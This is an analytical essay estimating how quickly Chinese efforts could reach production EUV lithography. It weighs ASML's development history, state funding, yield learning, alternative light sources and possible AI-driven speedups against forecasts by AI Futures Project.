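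## What could make newcomers faster or slower than ASML

ASML and its customers took 13 years to get from the first demonstration EUV machines to chips on sale. A newcomer could avoid some of that work because it knows which design succeeded and may have government funding. The earlier estimates of how much of ASML's time was hard to avoid roughly indicate how much time a newcomer could save.

| Stage of ASML's development | What a follower could skip | Years saved |
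|---|---|---|
| 1986–1997 | The search for backers | 8–9 |
| 1997–2006 | Xenon sources, years with a small team | 3 |
| 2006–2010 | Discharge sources | 1–2 |
| 2010–2016 | The first laser design, shortages of money | 1–2 |
| 2016–2019 | Nothing obvious | 0 |

Most of the time savings fall before 2006. China already has a prototype, so it has presumably made most of them, and a forecast that starts from the prototype should subtract only the 2 to 4 years in the later rows. The forecast may even need to add time for the mirrors, since China's optics still seem worse than ASML's were in 2006.

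### What a known design is worth

A Chinese team can start with the tin droplets that ASML now uses in its light source, whereas earlier engineers had to choose both the fuel and how to put it in front of the laser. In 2005, when Cymer hoped to have EUV ready for the 32 nm node, an article in Semiconductor Digest still listed xenon, tin and lithium as possible fuels. Fomenkov and colleagues list rotating cylinders, tapes, sprays and liquid jets as other ways to deliver the tin, all of which made more debris than droplets.

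AI Futures Project cites xenon as its example of a dead end that China can skip. Xenon emits most strongly near 11 nm, too far from the 13.5 nm that the mirrors reflect, and source makers began abandoning it in 2002. Skipping it shortens a forecast of 23 years from the start of a programme, but not one measured from the 2025 prototype.

China could still save up to two years on the laser by building ASML's final design from the start. ASML's engineers spent 2011 and 2012 replacing their first design with one that raised the power from 10 to 30 W, and only then added the weak first pulse.

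A newcomer would still have to make the pre-pulse work. Physicists had studied pre-pulses since the 1970s, according to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation*, yet ASML's suppliers had to test several set-ups before they found one that suited the machine. They later replaced the lenses that focused the laser with mirrors, because the lenses performed badly when hot. By 2017 a laboratory source could produce 375 W in short bursts, but ASML had reported holding no more than 210 W for an hour. Heat and tin debris build up only when a source runs hard for a long time, so a follower will face many of the same problems even if it has read about them.

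A follower can also choose a design the leader rejected. Chinese media praised the discharge source from Harbin as simpler, smaller and cheaper than ASML's. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* says such a source is cheap enough for inspection but predicts that it would make a production fab far more expensive. It identifies only one EUV scanner delivered with a discharge source, which went to imec in 2011, though this evidently leaves out ASML's demonstration machines.

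Stolen documents could fill some gaps in the published record. AI Futures Project says that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and that ASML reported more frequent attacks in 2023. Drawings and software would save design time, and former ASML staff can explain how to use them. A Chinese supplier would still have to make each part to the right tolerance.

### State money and guaranteed buyers

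ASML's suppliers had to decide for themselves whether EUV would ever be profitable. Early demand was for tens of machines a year, mostly to make phone chips. AI Futures Project thinks that China could want more than 100 a year for AI chips, and the Chinese government has already committed the money, so China does not have to repeat the long search for backers. This saves less time from the prototype onwards, perhaps a year, because ASML and Cymer had funding for most of that period.

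The government's money may be most useful for buying early scanners that are too slow to be profitable, which few private companies would pay for. Fomenkov and colleagues report that ten of ASML's first-generation light sources were running for more than five years, and that five systems went to customers, who learned on them while ASML was still raising the power. SMIC could do the same if it received five slow Chinese scanners around 2030. If it has to wait for a good one, it will probably then need more than the three years that ASML's customers took after 2016.

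State funding can also slow a newcomer, because it can sustain a toolmaker for years if its machines satisfy officials, even if chipmakers won't use them. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, rather than industrial engineers, had approved the country's lithography machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to run one.

Chinese projects also compete with each other. American Affairs (2026) describes two groups, one led by Huawei and the other made up of traditional toolmakers, vying for funding and influence. According to AI Futures Project, rival projects protect China against the failure of any one project but could leave none with enough resources to finish. Production capacity is probably harder to share than money, because SMIC has few advanced production lines and a wafer used to test one scanner can't be used to test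 another or to make chips.

### Learning on real wafers

ASML developed EUV with the world's best chipmakers. A TSMC director described TSMC and ASML as "one team". SMIC is much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. SMIC's engineers have never run an EUV process, and AI Futures Project expects them to have more trouble telling whether a fault comes from the scanner or from another step.

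Low yields make this harder. Suppose that engineers compare two groups of chips to find out whether a change to the scanner ruins some of the chips that would otherwise work. To have an 80% chance of noticing the damage, each group needs roughly this many chips:

n = 16 × (1 − Y) ÷ (Y × r²)

Y is the normal yield, and r is the share of good chips that the change ruins. If r is 2%, the results are as follows.

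| Normal yield | Chips in each group | Wafers in each group, at 300 chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,400 | 15 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 130 |
| 20% | 160,000 | 530 |

A fab with a 20% yield therefore needs 36 times as many wafers as one with a 90% yield to answer the same question. Real wafers differ from one another, which raises all three figures. Engineers can catch many faults earlier by measuring line widths and overlay, but rare faults may show up only in finished chips.

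The people who make the machines learn from repetition as well. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel called EUV mirror production "quite artisanal". He guessed that Zeiss has fewer than 1,000 people making them, all highly specialised, and put output at roughly 1,000 mirrors a year. A Chinese laboratory that equips two or three prototypes will make a few dozen mirrors, so its opticians will have much less practice, however good their instructions are.

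ASML took five to seven years to get from its first working machines to mass production. Patel attributes this to "production hell", the work of making the machines accurate, reliable and numerous. Knowing the design helps least at this stage. Experienced chipmakers with EUV scanners need an estimated three to five years before they can sell complex chips, and SMIC is likely to be at the slow end of that range. That would add as much as two years to ASML's timetable, enough to cancel half or all of the time saved by a known design and state money. A lack of suppliers for resist and mask inspection tools could add more.

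### Other ways to print fine lines

Several groups hope to avoid ASML's light source, or EUV altogether.

| Route | Developer | Demonstrated so far | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state microbunching (SSMB) | Tsinghua University and partners | The principle, in a storage ring | The light source |
| Free-electron laser | xLight | Prototype under construction in October 2025, no wafers exposed | The light source |
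| X-ray lithography | Substrate | 12 nm features on test wafers | The whole scanner |
| Nanoimprint | Canon | Machines on sale, no known production of advanced logic chips | The whole scanner |

SSMB uses a storage ring, in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light. In an ordinary ring, each electron gives off light independently, so the power rises in proportion to the number of electrons and is far too low for chipmaking. In SSMB, a laser gathers the electrons into slices thinner than the wavelength of the light they produce. Their light waves then add together, so the power rises with the square of the number of electrons.

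*Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (2026) describes a ring designed to produce 1 kW of EUV light, compared with about 600 W from ASML's best current source. The electron beam would carry half an ampere. Mirrors would have to store about 1 MW of laser light, close to the limit of present technology.

Nobody has built this ring. Deng (2025), in *Stochastic Cooling Enhanced Steady-State Microbunching*, reports a successful experiment at the MLS storage ring in Germany that tested the principle without making EUV light. Physicists are still studying what could disturb the beam, and *Longitudinal beam instability driven by coherent radiation in an SSMB laser modulator* (2026), which had Chinese state funding, examines one such problem. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing, but Tom's Hardware calls it academic and says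 the ring would be 100 to 150 metres around.

A working ring could spare China much of the four to five years of hard work on source power. It would save no time overall if the mirrors took longer than the source, and China would still have to build the rest of the scanner.

xLight's accelerator sends electrons through a long row of magnets, which make them emit light in step. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, say that one accelerator could supply up to 20 of ASML's scanners. They expect only a gradual improvement, because the speed of the wafer stage and the heating of the mirrors would soon become the limit.

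Substrate, an American start-up, has a more ambitious plan to make chips in its own factories with an X-ray machine that costs very roughly $40 million, a tenth of the price of ASML's High-NA scanner. (The company is unrelated to The Substrate, the newsletter that co-published AI Futures Project's forecast.) Substrate has exposed wafers at US national laboratories and shown lines 12 nm wide. Those lines repeated every 36 nm, while the most advanced nodes need lines that repeat every 20 to 22 nm, though Substrate may not have been trying for the tightest spacing. Its overlay of 1.6 nm is also looser than the 0.9 nm of ASML's latest EUV machines.

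X-rays with a wavelength of 6.5 nm would print lines with rougher edges than EUV, because a dose of 30 mJ/cm² would deliver about 10 photons per square nanometre, half as many as EUV at the same dose. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage the transistors underneath.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Substrate will need until the end of the decade at best, with two years to mature the process, one for customers to design chips and one to raise output. Rapidus will probably need seven or eight years from its founding, even though it bought proven scanners and licensed its process. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but says the staff who wrote the technical analysis had no access to confidential information.

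Canon's nanoimprint machines are further along as products, but defects still limit their use. None of these routes gives good reason to expect Chinese production before the mid-2030s.

### Where AI already helps

ASML did most of its development work before AI could write useful software or plan experiments. A newcomer can now use AI for both, and the gains so far are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

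Mask correction is the clearest case. ASML (2026) says it has used AI to speed up these calculations for more than a decade. Engineers still have to write each layer's recipe, which tells the software how to adjust the shapes on the mask. In *VPEvolve* (2026), a language model does this job. It reads process manuals, examines the layout around each printing error, edits the recipe and tests it in commercial correction software, with up to ten runs per case. The test cases come from a simplified 45 nm design kit, so they are easier than a real 5 nm layer. A fab would also have to confirm any recipe on wafers.

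ASML also uses AI on its machines. In early pilots, AI identified certain faults more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers. It has helped engineers explore over 12,000 component designs. It has also helped them tune the EUV source, which increased the power reaching the wafer at one customer. ASML doesn't say how large that increase was, and it reported all these results while promoting its work with the AI developer Mistral.

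China cannot copy all of this, because some of ASML's tools are trained on the terabytes of data that its machines generate, and the Shenzhen project has one prototype. General-purpose coding agents should help both sides more equally with the millions of lines of code that an EUV scanner runs on. China's immersion scanners could benefit sooner, because once engineers have measured the differences between two lenses, correcting for them is largely a computing problem.

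AI can also plan physical experiments. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tested agents on finding how long to expose a surface to each gas in atomic layer deposition. The agents usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, almost ten times fewer than an earlier machine-learning method, but about as many as human experts. Compared with an expert, they would therefore save only the time a person spends thinking between experiments.

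| Work | What sets the pace | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Control software and fault diagnosis | Engineers' time | Much of the work, with tests on the machine |
| Mask correction | Calculation and engineers' time | Most of the work before the wafer test |
| Optical and mechanical design | Simulation, then building parts | Explore more designs, avoid some failed parts |
| Polishing and coating mirrors | Months per mirror, accurate measurement | Plan corrections better |
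| New resists and other materials | Making and testing samples | Choose better candidates |
| Source and collector lifetime | Hours of running | Spot early signs of wear |
| Yield on finished chips | About three months per wafer | Choose better changes to try |

### How much time AI could save

If AI speeds up only part of a programme, the new duration is:

T = T₀ × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

T₀ is the original duration, p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. If AI makes 40% of a 12-year programme ten times faster, the programme still takes 12 × (0.6 + 0.4/10), or about 7.7 years.

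| Share of a 12-year programme that AI speeds up | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.6 years |
| 40% | 8.8 years | 7.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 60% | 7.2 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |

The share matters more than the speed. Going from ten times faster to instant saves only half a year in the 40% row, while raising the share from 40% to 60% saves more than two years.

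Nobody has measured this share for lithography. For the years after a prototype, 40% is probably generous, because ASML spent much of that time rebuilding light sources, running them and waiting for wafers. The formula also applies only if the work that gets faster was delaying the rest. Finishing the software two years early would not complete the scanner any sooner if the mirrors were still being polished.

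People who expect larger savings argue that AI could reduce the physical work too. AI Futures Project suggests that better simulations could replace some experiments, automated laboratories could run more, and automated researchers could learn more from each. A good enough simulation might, for instance, have shown Cymer that its first laser design would never reach high power. If AI also halved the time spent on the physical 60% in the example, the 12 years would fall to 4.1.

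There are good reasons to doubt such a large reduction. A simulation of tin debris needs measurements from real sources, and ASML has published few from its long runs. Fabs already run day and night, so automation would save less time there than in a university laboratory. Some tests measure endurance, and no analysis of the first week can prove that a part will last for years. Engineers could test ten parts at once, but they would have to build more sources. They could also run the parts harder, but the parts may then fail for different reasons than in normal use.

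The strongest case for AI is therefore that it could prevent failed attempts. Avoiding one mirror repolishing or one wafer trial saves months. AI systems have not yet shown that they can prevent failures better than experienced people, though they are improving quickly.

### Two forecasts from AI Futures Project

AI Futures Project published its late-2030s anchor for Chinese EUV in June 2026. Five months later, the organisation's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

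The two publications do not strictly contradict each other. The June forecast based its dates on ASML's history and excluded AI from its calculations, describing it as a large source of uncertainty. But accepting the November forecast means treating the late 2030s as a provisional estimate.

The November forecast is based mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, but that figure is for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. An AI that could replace every AI researcher might not have the skills to polish lithography mirrors, so the forecast of AI that surpasses experts in nearly every field matters more for lithography.

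Suppose China gained access to such AI at the start of 2028. On the June forecast's matched-machine dates of 2037 to 2039, it would then be 9 to 11 years from selling 5 nm chips made with its own EUV machines. If AI made 40% of the remaining work ten times faster, the chips would arrive between late 2033 and early 2035. If it also halved the time for physical work, they would arrive in 2031. The 2031 date requires AI to shorten mirror-making, endurance tests and wafer trials, which it has not yet done.

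China might also get the AI later than American companies. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. It would still need large numbers of AI chips to run many copies, and it is short of them. ASML and TSMC could use the same AI with far more data from working machines, so China might make today's chips years earlier without getting any closer to the leaders.
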